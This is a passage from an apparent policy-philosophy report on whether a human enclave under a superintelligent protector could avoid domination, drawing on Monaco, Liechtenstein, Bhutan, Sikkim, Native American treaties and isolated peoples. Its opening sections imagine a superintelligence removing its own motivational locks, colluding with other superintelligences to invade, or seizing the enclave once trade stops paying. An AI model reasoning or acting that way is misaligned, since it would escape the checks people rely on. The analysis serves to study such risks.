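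The more important question is whether the machine would still have the power to interfere. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an inner limit as a check if it is disabling, as a phobia is. Someone with a paralysing fear of heights cannot follow you on to a roof, even if they want to. A moral conviction is not disabling in this way, because people can abandon it, as the villagers at the well could. Luck's decent person may be in between, since torture is unthinkable to her now but her character could change over the years.

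A lock on the protector's motives would therefore remove domination only if the protector could not undo it, whether by rewriting itself or by building a successor without it. Lovett and Pettit require that the weaker party be protected whatever the stronger party might come to want, and a protector that could never want to interfere would meet that requirement. If the protector could remove the lock, the residents would still be in its power, even if it was never likely to remove it and interference was therefore improbable. Sparrow similarly allows that human freedom might survive if the machine's design made it impossible for it to want to act against human interests.

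Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that fixing its motives would make any mistake about human interests permanent. This second risk is smaller for an enclave, because the protector's motives would only have to rule out interference, not define a good life. But someone would still have to define interference, and if the definition left out false data or planted ideas, the protector would be free to use them. Anyone who could still change the protector's motives would also have power over the residents.

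### Several superintelligences

If Rost's suggestion worked and several superintelligences restrained one another, no single one could invade the enclave at will. Republicans disagree about whether that would be enough. According to Lovett and Pettit, some think the weaker party's allies can control the stronger party's power, while others insist that the weaker party must control it, directly or indirectly. The arrangement might satisfy the first group, but it would satisfy the second only if the residents had some say in how the superintelligences restrained one another.

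The superintelligences might also act together. They would dominate the residents as a capable team if each knew that the others would join an invasion if they wanted one, and if they all knew how to organise it. The would-be muggers in the park are not such a team, because they don't know each other's wishes and dare not ask. Machines that watched one another closely enough to prevent a solo invasion would know a good deal about one another's wishes, and could probably produce a plan at once. Like the café customers, they might then leave the residents in peace but need only change their minds to act.

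The machines might be less able to act together if each had reason to fear that the others would treat a proposal to invade as a threat to themselves. Conflicting interests would also make cooperation harder. This balance could free the residents from domination by any single superintelligence. The machines as a group would probably still have the power to interfere, but would be unlikely to use it as long as they had reasons to distrust one another.

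### Bargains worth keeping

A protector might also hold back because it gained from trading with the residents. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other side does. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides can expect to gain more from many small trades over time than from a war.

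Suppose trade with the enclave is worth 1 unit a year to the protector, which values each year's gains about 1% less than the previous year's. Trade that continues forever is then worth about 100 units. If seizing the enclave would bring in 50, the protector does better by keeping the bargain. If it later learns to make for itself 70% of what it buys from the enclave, the remaining trade is worth only about 30 units, and seizure becomes the better choice even though the residents have done nothing differently. A superintelligence would probably reach that point eventually.

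A bargain can reduce domination as well as the chance of interference, and republicans cannot dismiss it just because it works only through incentives. Criminal law also works largely by threatening penalties, and it does not stop every determined murderer. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible, and Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, can be enough to keep the powerful from using some of their powers. Residents who could withdraw their trade would also have a penalty to threaten.

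The enclave could punish its protector by withholding trade, but the penalty could never exceed the value of that trade. This might be enough to deter the protector from closing a newspaper, since it would gain little and might lose years of trade. It would be a poor defence against complete seizure, which would leave the residents with nothing to withhold. The threat of losing valuable trade would make seizure unlikely, but the protector could still seize the enclave whenever it was willing to give up that trade.

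## Monaco, Liechtenstein and Bhutan: states under a stronger neighbour

Monaco, Liechtenstein and Bhutan are the best real examples for anyone who thinks an enclave could govern itself. Each makes its own laws and has a seat at the United Nations (UN), but leaves some of its affairs to a stronger neighbour. That neighbour could also occupy it. France could take Monaco within hours, and Switzerland could do the same to Liechtenstein, though India would have more trouble taking Bhutan. But Sikkim, another Himalayan kingdom, also lived under India's protection until India absorbed it in 1975.

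### Handing over part of sovereignty

Zbigniew Dumienski, who studies small states, argues that microstates are defined more by protection than by size. According to Edge Induced Cohesion's *I Get By With A Little Help From My Friends* (2015), a blog essay on his theory, he defines a microstate as a sovereign country that was free to "unilaterally depute" some attributes of its sovereignty to stronger countries, which protect its political and economic viability in exchange. Nine countries, not including Bhutan, meet his definition. Four are in Europe (Liechtenstein, San Marino, Monaco and Andorra), and five are Pacific island states that rely on New Zealand or the United States.

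On this account, a microstate is like a shopkeeper who hires a security firm. The guards are stronger than the shopkeeper, but he chose them, still runs the shop, and can hire someone else next year. The comparison holds only if the state arranges its protection "unilaterally". If the firm had forced the contract on the shopkeeper, or if he needed its consent to cancel, he would be paying a protection racket.

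### Monaco and the interests of France

Monaco covers about two square kilometres of the Mediterranean coast and has had several protectors. Heraldica's *Monaco*, a history of the principality, describes periods under Spain, France and Sardinia, then France again. In 1641 France promised to respect the prince's full liberty and sovereignty, and did so for about 150 years. In 1793, during the French Revolution, an elected assembly in Monaco deposed the ruling Grimaldi family and asked to join France, which agreed. The family got Monaco back in 1814.

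A July 1918 treaty with France governed Monaco for most of the twentieth century. The reigning prince's only son was unmarried, and the next in line was a German duke, whom France would not accept during its war with Germany. France guaranteed Monaco's territory as if it were part of France. In return, Monaco promised to exercise its sovereignty "in complete conformity with" French political, military, naval and economic interests. Letters attached to the treaty required French approval for new embassies, the choice of diplomats and any new treaty. Anyone inheriting the throne also needed French approval, and French forces could enter Monaco with or without the prince's consent. The two governments kept the treaty secret until 1919.

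France made little use of some of these powers. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Guibal, 2004), a report to the French parliament, it never used its veto over the succession. But in 1956, Prince Rainier III told the French government of his plans to marry Grace Kelly before the wedding. The foreign ministry replied with congratulations, which Heraldica treats as the prior understanding that the treaty required. The exchange harmed nobody, but it is a good example of what Pettit means by acting with someone else's permission, because a head of state cleared his marriage with another country's government.

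Relations between France and Monaco broke down in 1962 over control of a radio station. News.mc recounts that Rainier dismissed his French-appointed minister of state that January after a fierce argument. French President Charles de Gaulle used the dispute to reopen every other question between them, above all tax. Thousands of French people and companies had moved their legal address to Monaco to avoid French taxes. TIME's *Monaco* reported that de Gaulle gave the principality six months to change its tax laws or lose its privileges.

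*A crisis and new Franco-Monegasque agreements*, the Gouvernement Princier de Monaco's account, reports that from May, Monegasques who lived or worked in France came under the rules for foreigners. On 12 October France set up customs and police controls at the border, and six days later it began charging international postage. These measures were milder than a blockade, though people often call them one. A Monegasque businessman complained that "Berlin has its wall of shame, but we have our wall of ridicule," and TIME described customs officers darting about in vans and on motorcycles, making nuisances of themselves.

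The two sides settled in 1963. Monaco began to tax a company's profits if more than a quarter of them were earned abroad, and French citizens living in Monaco lost their tax exemption. A French diplomat told TIME that both sides had made concessions, and the magazine thought Rainier had done well to win any from de Gaulle.

France did all this without soldiers, mostly by withdrawing things it had been providing, such as cheap post and an open border. It was legally entitled to do so, but it still interfered under this report's definition, because it was penalising Monaco for its tax laws. Anzilotti had worried about this kind of dependence in Austria's case, and a protector could put the same pressure on an enclave that relied on it for supplies.

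### How Monaco got better terms

Monaco joined the UN on 28 May 1993, with French help, while the 1918 treaty was still in force. Its seat meant that other states were willing to treat Monaco as one of them, not that it was free to run its own foreign policy.

Monaco had sought a new treaty since 1945 and signed one with France in October 2002, which France ratified three years later. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant la ratification du traité* (2003) contains the text and the French government's explanation of it. Monaco now only has to inform France of changes to the succession. It consults France on foreign policy but no longer needs its prior agreement. French troops can enter Monaco only at the prince's request or with his consent, unless the country faces a grave and immediate threat and its public authorities have stopped functioning normally.

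The treaty is still lopsided. Monaco must keep its actions in line with France's fundamental interests, while France only has to take Monaco's into account. Guibal acknowledges the imbalance and calls it in keeping with the nature of things. Neither country can end the treaty alone, which fits poorly with the idea that Monaco delegates its powers unilaterally. According to a French senator's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Cerisier-ben Guiga, 2005), Monaco's banks operate under French banking law, and seconded French officials do the country's tax and customs work.

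France also charged for the concessions. About 200 French residents of Monaco became liable for France's wealth tax. France reset its annual payment to Monaco from shared value-added tax at 108 million euros, compared with an average of more than 125 million in the late 1990s.

Applying to join the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, helped Monaco renegotiate a 1930 convention with France that reserved senior posts in Monaco's government for French officials. In *The Principality of Monaco’s application for membership of the Council of Europe* (2004), the Council's Parliamentary Assembly called this discrimination against Monaco's own citizens and recommended delaying membership until talks with France had opened the way to change. France agreed to a new text, and Monaco joined that October, although French officials kept priority over other foreigners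 for some sensitive posts.

The Council of Europe had influence because France was a member and cared about its standing there, even though the Council had no army and no power over France's borders. In the Council's *A small state on a larger stage*, Monaco's ambassador, Gabriel Revel, says the process strengthened the principality's sovereignty. Monaco held the presidency of the Council's Committee of Ministers for the first time from May to November 2026.

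### Liechtenstein and the right to end a treaty

The League of Nations rejected Liechtenstein's 1920 application for membership, with only Switzerland voting in favour. The examining committee objected that Liechtenstein had no army and had delegated some of its sovereign powers to others. Some of the committee's information was out of date. Liechtenstein had already renounced its economic treaty with Austria, and either side could end the arrangement under which Switzerland handled Liechtenstein's foreign affairs.

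After the refusal, Liechtenstein handed more functions to Switzerland through a postal agreement in 1921 and a customs treaty signed in 1923, which took effect on 1 January 1924. Under the treaty, Swiss customs law applies in Liechtenstein, and Swiss officers guard its border with Austria. Either country can end the treaty with a year's notice.

In 1949 a United Nations committee considered whether Liechtenstein could become a party to the statute of the International Court of Justice. A minority repeated the League's objection that Liechtenstein had yielded important parts of its sovereignty and was not an independent state. The majority said that Liechtenstein had all the qualifications of a state and that small states most needed the protection of law. Liechtenstein joined the UN in 1990.

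The League's objection is also the most serious one to Dumienski's theory. His definition uses almost the same words as the League committee's, but he treats deputing powers as a way of exercising sovereignty, while the committee treated it as a way of losing it. One way to decide between them is to check whether the small state can still act independently when it disagrees with its protector.

On 6 December 1992, Swiss voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area, which extends the European Union's single market to some of its neighbours. A week later, Liechtenstein's voters approved it. The two governments then adjusted their customs treaty, and Liechtenstein joined in 1995 without Switzerland. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Liechtenstein had given up its independence. Monaco's dependence on France seems much closer to the kind of dependence the League of Nations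 meant.

### The right of a village to secede

Since 2003, Liechtenstein's constitution has also given each of the country's eleven communes, or municipalities, the right to secede. The smallest has about 500 people. According to the Princely House of Liechtenstein's *The main Changes to the Constitution at a Glance* (2024), the decision belongs to the majority of the commune's resident voters.

Under the constitution itself, a commune can start the process of leaving but cannot complete it alone. According to Constitute Project's *Liechtenstein 1921 (rev. 2020)*, the process starts with a majority vote, and a law or a treaty must then settle the terms. Every law needs the prince's approval, and if the terms are set by treaty, the commune must vote a second time. Andreeva, in *Article 4 of the Constitution of Liechtenstein*, adds that the clause exposed gaps in international law. No commune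 has tried to use the clause.

Another clause lets 1,500 voters force a referendum on abolishing the monarchy, and the prince's emergency decrees cannot restrict this right. Liechtenstein's prince is unusually powerful for a European monarch, but his subjects can lawfully remove his family from power. Pettit would count this as a real check, and the residents of an enclave would have nothing like it against their protector.

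### Bhutan and India's advice

Under a 1910 treaty, Britain guided Bhutan's foreign relations and promised not to interfere in its internal affairs. After independence, India took over the arrangement. In the 1949 treaty, which Refworld reproduces, India promised "no interference in the internal administration of Bhutan", and Bhutan agreed to be guided by India's advice in its foreign relations. India also agreed to pay Bhutan 500,000 rupees a year and to return about 32 square miles of land.

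Of all these treaties, this one comes closest to the promise that a protector would make to an enclave. Under its appeal procedure, a dispute that the two governments could not settle within three months went to three arbitrators. Each side chose one, and Bhutan also chose the chairman, who had to be an Indian judge. This gave Bhutan some real protection, since it could look for the judge most likely to be fair. But a majority of the panel would probably be Indian, and India would have to carry out any ruling against itself.

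India stayed out of Bhutan's internal affairs even when Bhutan's government began driving out members of the Nepali-speaking minority around 1990. About 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal, and India treated the matter as one for Bhutan and Nepal to resolve. If an enclave's protector kept its promise not to interfere this strictly, it would protect the enclave's government but not everyone living under it.

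The *India-Bhutan Friendship Treaty* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2007) removed the clause about guidance. *India, Bhutan update friendship treaty* (APFA News, 2007) quotes Bhutan's king as saying that the two countries now stood as "close friends and equal partners". The new treaty commits each side to respect the other's independence, and neither may let its territory be used against the other. However, Bhutan can still import arms only as long as India is satisfied that Bhutan's intentions are friendly. Although the treaty raised Bhutan's status, it also dropped the explicit promise not to interfere in Bhutan's internal administration and replaced arbitration with negotiation, which left Bhutan without an independent way to complain.

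Six years later, on 1 July 2013, India stopped subsidising the cooking gas and kerosene it sold to Bhutan, and prices jumped. Bhutan's governing party, whose leader had sought closer contact with China, had led in the first round of the election but lost the second on 13 July. India restored the subsidies within weeks. Indian officials said the subsidy agreement had expired at the end of June, and it is impossible to know how many votes the prices changed. But many Bhutanese concluded that India had withdrawn the subsidies because of their government's contact with China. A government that wished to avoid a repeat would hesitate to approach China, even if India never mentioned the subject.

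In June 2017 Chinese soldiers began building a road on the Doklam plateau, which both Bhutan and China claim. Indian troops crossed over from Sikkim and blocked them, and the two armies faced each other until late August. Bhutan protested to China about the road. India said it had acted in coordination with Bhutan, but Bhutan never publicly said it had asked for the troops. India was defending itself as well as its ally, because the plateau lies close to the narrow strip of land that connects India's north-east to the rest of the country.

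Bhutan remains close to India. The king visited India twice in 2025, according to the Embassy of India in Thimphu, and one trip included a river port and freight terminal in Assam. That September the two governments announced plans for Bhutan's first two railways, both running from India. Bhutan was still negotiating its border with China, with which it had no diplomatic relations. Its 2007 treaty with India remained in force in 2026, and neither country can end it alone.

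### How Sikkim disappeared

A 1950 treaty made Sikkim a protectorate of India with autonomy in its internal affairs. India controlled its defence, foreign relations and communications, and could station troops anywhere in the country. Much of the population was of Nepali descent and resented a political system that favoured the royal family and its supporters. When protests broke out in 1973, the king asked India to restore order. India did so, and an Indian official took charge of the administration.

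On 9 April 1975 Indian soldiers disarmed the palace guard in Sikkim. Five days later, Sikkim voted by 59,637 to 1,496 to abolish the monarchy and become part of India. It became an Indian state in May. In 1978 Morarji Desai, India's prime minister, said that the annexation had been wrong but he could not undo it.

Many Sikkimese had good reasons to want the king gone, and those who had lived under an unfair system gained political rights in a large democracy. But the ballot combined two questions, so voters could not remove the king and keep Sikkim a separate country. Monaco's independence ended similarly in 1793, when a revolt against the local ruler led to union with the protector. An enclave could end the same way if its residents disliked their government enough to ask the protector to replace it, and the protector agreed.

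Sikkim had given up more than Bhutan had and was less visible to other countries. Bhutan had joined the UN in 1971, with India's support, whereas Sikkim had no seat. UN membership could not have stopped the Indian army, but India would have found it much harder to present absorbing a member state as an internal matter.

| Small state and neighbour | What it handed over | What it kept | When the neighbour applied pressure | What restrained the neighbour |
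|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco and France | Defence, customs, much banking supervision and, until 2005, the final say on treaties and the succession | Its prince, parliament and constitution | 1918, over a German heir; 1962–63, over tax | Limited aims, embarrassment and, later, the Council of Europe |
| Liechtenstein and Switzerland | Customs, much of its trade policy and some diplomacy | Its own laws and monarchy, and the freedom to join a European market alone | No crisis comparable to Monaco's | Treaties that either side can end, and little to gain from annexation |
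| Bhutan and India | Guidance of its foreign policy until 2007; India still has a say over arms imports | Internal government and, since 1971, a UN seat | 2013, shortly before an election | UN membership and the risk of pushing Bhutan towards China |
| Sikkim and India | Defence, foreign relations and communications | Internal autonomy, on paper | 1973–75 | Very little |

### What an enclave would lack

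Few people would say that the Monegasques lack dignity because France is so much stronger. Someone hopeful about enclaves could conclude that people can live beside overwhelming power and keep their dignity. A republican would say the Monegasques keep theirs because other states, courts, voters and newspapers limit what France can do with its power. If so, Monaco's example should reassure people in an enclave only if somebody can check their protector.

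The four cases fit the republican explanation better. Monaco's terms were harshest in 1918, when it had no outside body to turn to and signed in secret. They improved after it had joined the UN and while a European institution was examining its relations with France. Sikkim had the fewest outside connections and no longer exists as a state. Four cases can't prove much, especially as three of them, Monaco, Liechtenstein and Bhutan, are states that survived. Of the 39 members of the German Confederation, founded in 1815, only Austria, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg are independent countries today.

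Some of what restrained these neighbours would probably not restrain a superintelligence overseeing a human enclave. Many people in France and Monaco know one another. About 12,000 French citizens lived in Monaco in 1984, and many others worked there. A French customs officer who held up a baker's van in 1962 had to face the baker, and de Gaulle's government had to face the newspaper coverage. A superintelligence might have no relatives inside the enclave and no voters to answer to, and it might not care about public embarrassment.

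The two sides could also understand each other. Monaco's lawyers could read a French draft and see which clause would cause trouble in ten years, whereas an enclave's lawyers would be negotiating with something far better than they are at foreseeing how a clause could be used. Rost's doubts about oversight without comparable minds apply here even if the protector is polite.

Small states have also been able to change protectors. Monaco exchanged Spanish protection for French in 1641, and Liechtenstein moved from Austria's side to Switzerland's after Austria-Hungary collapsed. But a rival power nearby is not always an advantage. China's presence gives India a reason to treat Bhutan well, but it is also why India cares so much about who governs Bhutan, and it did not stop India from annexing Sikkim. An enclave among several superintelligences might likewise become territory that they competed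 to control.

Small states have benefited from waiting, because human protectors lose wars, have revolutions and change governments. The Grimaldi family has outlasted the Republic of Genoa, the Spanish Empire and the Kingdom of Sardinia. When France refused to revise the 1918 treaty, Monaco could wait half a century for a French government that would. Waiting would help an enclave less if its protector did not age, fall from power or forget its aims.

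The stronger countries also benefit from these arrangements. France has a say over banks in Monaco, and India has a friendly country between itself and China. An enclave might have nothing comparable to offer, and as described in the previous section, a bargain fails once the protector no longer needs what it gets in return.

The comparison does hold in two respects. First, the stronger neighbour has little to gain from taking the small state. France would gain very little from two more square kilometres of coast, and a superintelligence with a galaxy might gain even less from one more planet. Second, the neighbours mostly applied pressure over matters that affected them directly, such as a German heir, lost taxes or contact with China. France did not concern itself with how Monaco ran its schools. A protector might likewise ignore nearly everything residents did but react sharply to a few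 things, most obviously the building of a rival superintelligence.

Of these arrangements, Liechtenstein's would be the best for an enclave to copy, because Liechtenstein can cancel its customs treaty and has shown that it can disagree with Switzerland. But the right to cancel is useful only for services that the small state could get elsewhere or provide for itself, as Liechtenstein could by hiring its own customs officers. Cancelling a treaty would not remove the protector's ability to invade an enclave.

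## Native American reservations and isolated peoples

Monaco could turn to a European institution for help with France, and Liechtenstein can cancel its customs treaty. Native American nations also had treaties, but once Britain, France and Spain stopped competing for their friendship, no outside power was left to help enforce those treaties. The United States wrote the laws, ran the courts that interpreted them and commanded the army. Isolated peoples such as the Sentinelese of the Indian Ocean have even less power, because they have no treaty and almost certainly don't know that a law protects them. Pessimists about an enclave would expect promises to such communities to fail.

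### The Cherokee in court

By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, a legislature, courts and schools, on land the United States had guaranteed them in several treaties. Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there. In 1828 and 1829 it passed laws that divided the territory among its own counties and annulled Cherokee law. In a complaint recorded by the U.S. Supreme Court, the Cherokee said that a Cherokee official who carried out a death sentence under Cherokee law would now be guilty of murder. The Cherokee asked the president for the protection the treaties promised, and he answered that he had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws. The commander of the federal troops said his men would help Georgia enforce those laws.

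In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that the Cherokee were a state, capable of governing themselves, but ruled that they could not bring the case because they were not a foreign state. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to "that of a ward to his guardian". He added that if the Cherokee had suffered wrongs, this was not the court that could redress them. The comparison is incomplete because a court normally supervises a guardian and can replace a bad one, but nobody supervised the United States.

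A year later, the missionary Samuel Worcester brought much the same dispute back to the Court. Georgia had sentenced him to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence, and as an American citizen he could appeal. This time, in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. He wrote that "Protection does not imply the destruction of the protected" and quoted Vattel's view that a weak state can accept protection and keep its own government.

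Marshall also had to interpret a clause in a 1785 treaty with the Cherokee that gave Congress the right of "managing all their affairs". He read it as a clause about trade. He did not believe the Cherokee had surrendered their self-government through a phrase slipped into an article on another subject, and he thought the chiefs, who signed with a mark, had probably relied on an interpreter. An enclave's residents would want their own agreement read the same way, and would need a judge to do so, since their protector would understand its wording much better than they did.

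The ruling did not prevent the removal of the Cherokee. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), wrote that Georgia and President Andrew Jackson both flouted the ruling. Jackson's supposed reply, that Marshall could enforce his own opinion, is hearsay. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up the homeland, and the Senate ratified it. The treaty promised that their new home, in what is now Oklahoma, would be free of state control for ever. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokee who remained in the homeland, and the government sent them west. A common estimate is that about 4,000 of 16,000 people died in the camps and on the journey, which became known as the Trail of Tears.

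Marshall recounts that when the English, French and Spanish were rivals in North America, they courted the tribes with presents because a tribe could be a useful friend or a dangerous enemy. After the Revolutionary War, the United States needed peace less and could "assume a higher tone". The tribes had lost most of their bargaining power, though their legal arguments were as good as before.

### The three-quarters rule

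Under the 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, no sale of their shared land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. This safeguard looks ideal for an enclave.

In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for a plan to divide the reservation into family plots and open the rest to settlers. The government's agent counted 562 adult men, which put support at 81%. Later Interior Department figures showed 639 men aged 21 or over, which put support at 71%, 23 signatures short of the number required. Many of the men also said interpreters had misled them about the terms, including the price. They protested to Congress in 1899, but the next year Congress passed a modified version of the plan by attaching it to a bill about a reservation in Idaho.

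Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) held that neither the missing signatures nor the alleged fraud mattered, because Congress could override the treaty. The Court said that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, and that anyone it had injured should ask Congress for redress. The government set aside 480,000 acres of grazing land and agreed to pay for the rest, which the Court described as "a mere change in the form of investment", although the owners had not agreed to it. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934.

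The Court supported its decision with a passage from an 1886 case. According to the passage, the tribes were weak and helpless, largely because of how the federal government had treated them, and from this weakness "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". This is a very clear example of what worries republicans. The government used its duty to look after people as a reason to control them, and its own past conduct had created the need. If an enclave came to rely on its protector's medicines, the protector might use a similar argument to justify controlling it.

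### Self-government that Congress forgot to end

The Creek, who now call themselves the Muscogee Nation, had an even stronger promise. After the United States forced them out of Georgia and Alabama, it gave them legal title to land in the West, and in 1856 it assured them of an "unrestricted right of self-government" there. Congress then took most of this away. It abolished their courts in 1898 and pressured them into dividing their land into private plots in 1901. In 1906 it gave the president power to dismiss their chief, limited their council to meeting 30 days a year and put the Interior Department in charge of their schools.

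Congress nearly dissolved the Creek government altogether that year. Some members seem to have hesitated because they feared that an existing law would give part of the land to the railroads. Federal policy later became friendlier. Congress allowed the Creek to adopt a constitution in 1936, and they re-established their courts in 1982. By 2020 they had an elected chief and council, a police force, three hospitals, more than 2,000 employees and an annual budget of over $350 million.

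In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Creek reservation still existed. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, had argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him for crimes committed on Creek land. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed, writing for the majority that Congress could break its promise of a reservation but "it must say so", and that in more than a century it never had. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought that a series of laws passed before Oklahoma became a state in 1907 had together ended the reservation. SCOTUSblog estimated that the decision affected about 19 million acres, the whole eastern half of the state, including the reservations of neighbouring tribes.

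The Creek case counts against the most pessimistic view, that self-rule is only a pretense if a stronger party can end it. The Creek kept enough of their government through the worst decades to rebuild the rest. But they owed this partly to railroads, a later change in public opinion and one judge's vote. Gorsuch's rule also gives them some protection, because politicians may be reluctant to vote openly for breaking a promise. A superintelligence with no voters might not share that reluctance.

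### After *McGirt*

Oklahoma sentenced Victor Castro-Huerta, who is not Native American, to 35 years in prison for severely neglecting his five-year-old Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. After *McGirt*, a state court threw out the conviction because the crime had happened on a reservation, and he then accepted a seven-year sentence in a federal plea deal. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the state could prosecute such cases. It also declared that Indian country is part of the surrounding state, abandoning the separation Marshall had described in *Worcester*.

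The majority had a serious practical argument. Federal prosecutors in two Oklahoma districts were opening only 22% and 31% of the serious cases referred to them, and some offenders had gone free. A stronger government may sometimes step in because people really are being hurt. Yet the Cherokee Nation, whose citizen was the victim, argued against giving the state this power. The two cases raised different legal questions, but the eight justices who sat in both took the same side each time. The result changed because Ruth Bader Ginsburg had died and Amy Coney Barrett had replaced her, and the tribes could not have had much influence over either event.

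Courts have continued to limit how far *McGirt* applies. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives on the reservation and works for the tribe, argued that she owed Oklahoma no income tax. KGOU's *Oklahoma Supreme Court rules 'McGirt' precedent doesn't apply in state income tax* (2025) reports that the state court ruled against her six to three. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen* (2026). The reporter Emma Rowland quotes Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, calling the result a matter of "fairness for all four million Oklahomans", while the Cherokee Nation's attorney general called the state ruling an attempt to minimise tribal sovereignty.

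In November 2026 the Muscogee Nation was back in a federal appeals court, arguing that it can prosecute Native Americans who belong to other tribes, as Pablo (2026) reported in *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction*. Tribal institutions have meanwhile grown, and the Choctaw Nation's courts have handled a 1,000% increase in cases, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026). Tribal governments in Oklahoma are therefore busier than they have been for more than a century, but they cannot be sure which powers they will have in five years.

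### Local control and youth suicide in British Columbia

Legal cases show who has power, but not whether limited self-government improves people's lives. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), by the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde. They counted youth suicides from 1987 to 1992 in the 196 First Nations communities, or bands, of British Columbia. Some bands had rates hundreds of times the national average, while more than half had no youth suicides.

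Chandler and Lalonde then checked each band for six signs of control over its own affairs and culture. The signs were some degree of self-government, efforts to secure title to traditional land, buildings set aside for cultural use, and some control over schools, over health care, and over police and fire services. Bands with none of the six had about 138 youth suicides per 100,000 young people a year, and bands with all six had none. Self-government was associated with the largest difference in the suicide rate of any single sign, at about 18 per 100,000 in bands that had it and 121 in bands that did not. Chandler and Lalonde found a similar pattern in data for 1993 to 2000.

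The study does not establish that self-government prevented deaths, because bands were not assigned it at random. A community in less distress may find it easier to run a clinic or win a negotiation. Wealth, remoteness or good local leaders could also affect both self-government and death rates among young people. Because the study compares communities, it cannot show whether the young people who died were the ones who felt the lack of local control.

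Small numbers are another problem. A band with 50 young people and a true rate of 100 suicides per 100,000 a year would average 0.3 suicides over six years, so it would have about a 74% chance of recording none. Many of the bands with no suicides may have recorded none by chance because they were small. Chance is less likely to explain why the rate falls steadily as the number of signs rises, because that comparison pools many bands.

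Every band in the study was subject to Canada's final authority, so even if local control does prevent suicides, the findings can't show what freedom from that authority would be worth. They do give some support to the view that running one's own schools and clinics is valuable even when a stronger government could take them back.

### North Sentinel Island and the Jarawa

The Sentinelese live on a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in India's Andaman Islands. Estimates of their population range from about 50 to 200. They have good reason to dislike visitors. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair, the colonial capital. All of them fell ill, the couple died, and Portman sent the children back with presents.

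Indian officials began leaving gifts on the beach of North Sentinel Island in the 1960s, and in 1991 some islanders waded out to take coconuts from visitors' hands. The government ended these trips later in the decade. It now bans anyone from approaching within about five kilometres and checks on the island from a distance. After the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who landed in 2018, India did not try to punish them. Police searched for his body by boat but gave up to avoid a clash with the islanders. In March 2025 police arrested another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, who had landed briefly and left a can of cola and a coconut.

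The Sentinelese meet most of the tests for self-government set out earlier. They make their own rules, nobody manages their births, and India wants nothing from them. But they cannot appeal to India, since they probably do not know that it claims their island. Their situation is the nearest real equivalent to life under Tegmark's protector god, although India does not direct what happens on the island.

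India has treated the Jarawa, a people of about 400 on the larger islands nearby, much worse. A main road runs through their reserve. In 2002 the Supreme Court of India ordered the local authorities to close that stretch, but they kept it open. Tourists travelled along it in convoys, hoping to see Jarawa by the roadside. Campaigners called these trips "human safaris". In 2012 *The Observer* published a video in which a man tells Jarawa women to dance in return for food. The Court banned tourists from the road in January 2013 and let them back about seven weeks later. A sea route that opened in 2017 gave travellers an alternative, but the traffic continued.

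The women in the video lost standing because strangers treated them as a roadside attraction, though they were probably no hungrier afterwards. The harm required no change in official policy. The law protected the Jarawa throughout, but bus companies and tourists had an interest in ignoring it, and the Jarawa had no practical way to complain.

### Brazil's no-contact policy

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials went looking for isolated peoples, won them over with metal tools and settled them near government posts. Large numbers then died of influenza, measles and other diseases to which they had no immunity. Sydney Possuelo, who had led some of these expeditions, helped persuade the government to change this policy in 1987. Its Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, now tries to keep outsiders away and plans contact only when a group's survival is in danger. Funai has more than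 a hundred reports of isolated groups but has confirmed fewer than thirty.

One of the people it protected was a man whose name nobody ever learned, the last survivor of a people whom ranchers had probably killed. He lived alone in the state of Rondônia and refused every approach, so Funai left him tools and seeds and kept ranchers off about 8,000 hectares of forest around him, under a temporary order that officials had to keep renewing. He died in his hammock in 2022, after some 26 years alone.

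Protection elsewhere is patchy. Survival International, a London-based organisation that campaigns for tribal peoples, counted 196 isolated groups in ten countries in an October 2025 report, and warned that half could disappear within ten years because of logging, mining and other threats. The forecast deserves some caution because it comes from a campaign group, but the threats are real. In September 2025 a Peruvian government commission voted against creating a reserve of more than a million hectares for isolated peoples near the Brazilian border. Indigenous organisations had sought the reserve for about two decades.

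### Walker and Hill against Survival International

In June 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Protecting Isolated Tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, that governments should plan contact with isolated peoples. They thought the no-contact policy rested on two doubtful assumptions: that such small groups could survive in the long run if left alone, and that they would still choose isolation if they knew that contact need not mean massacre or slavery.

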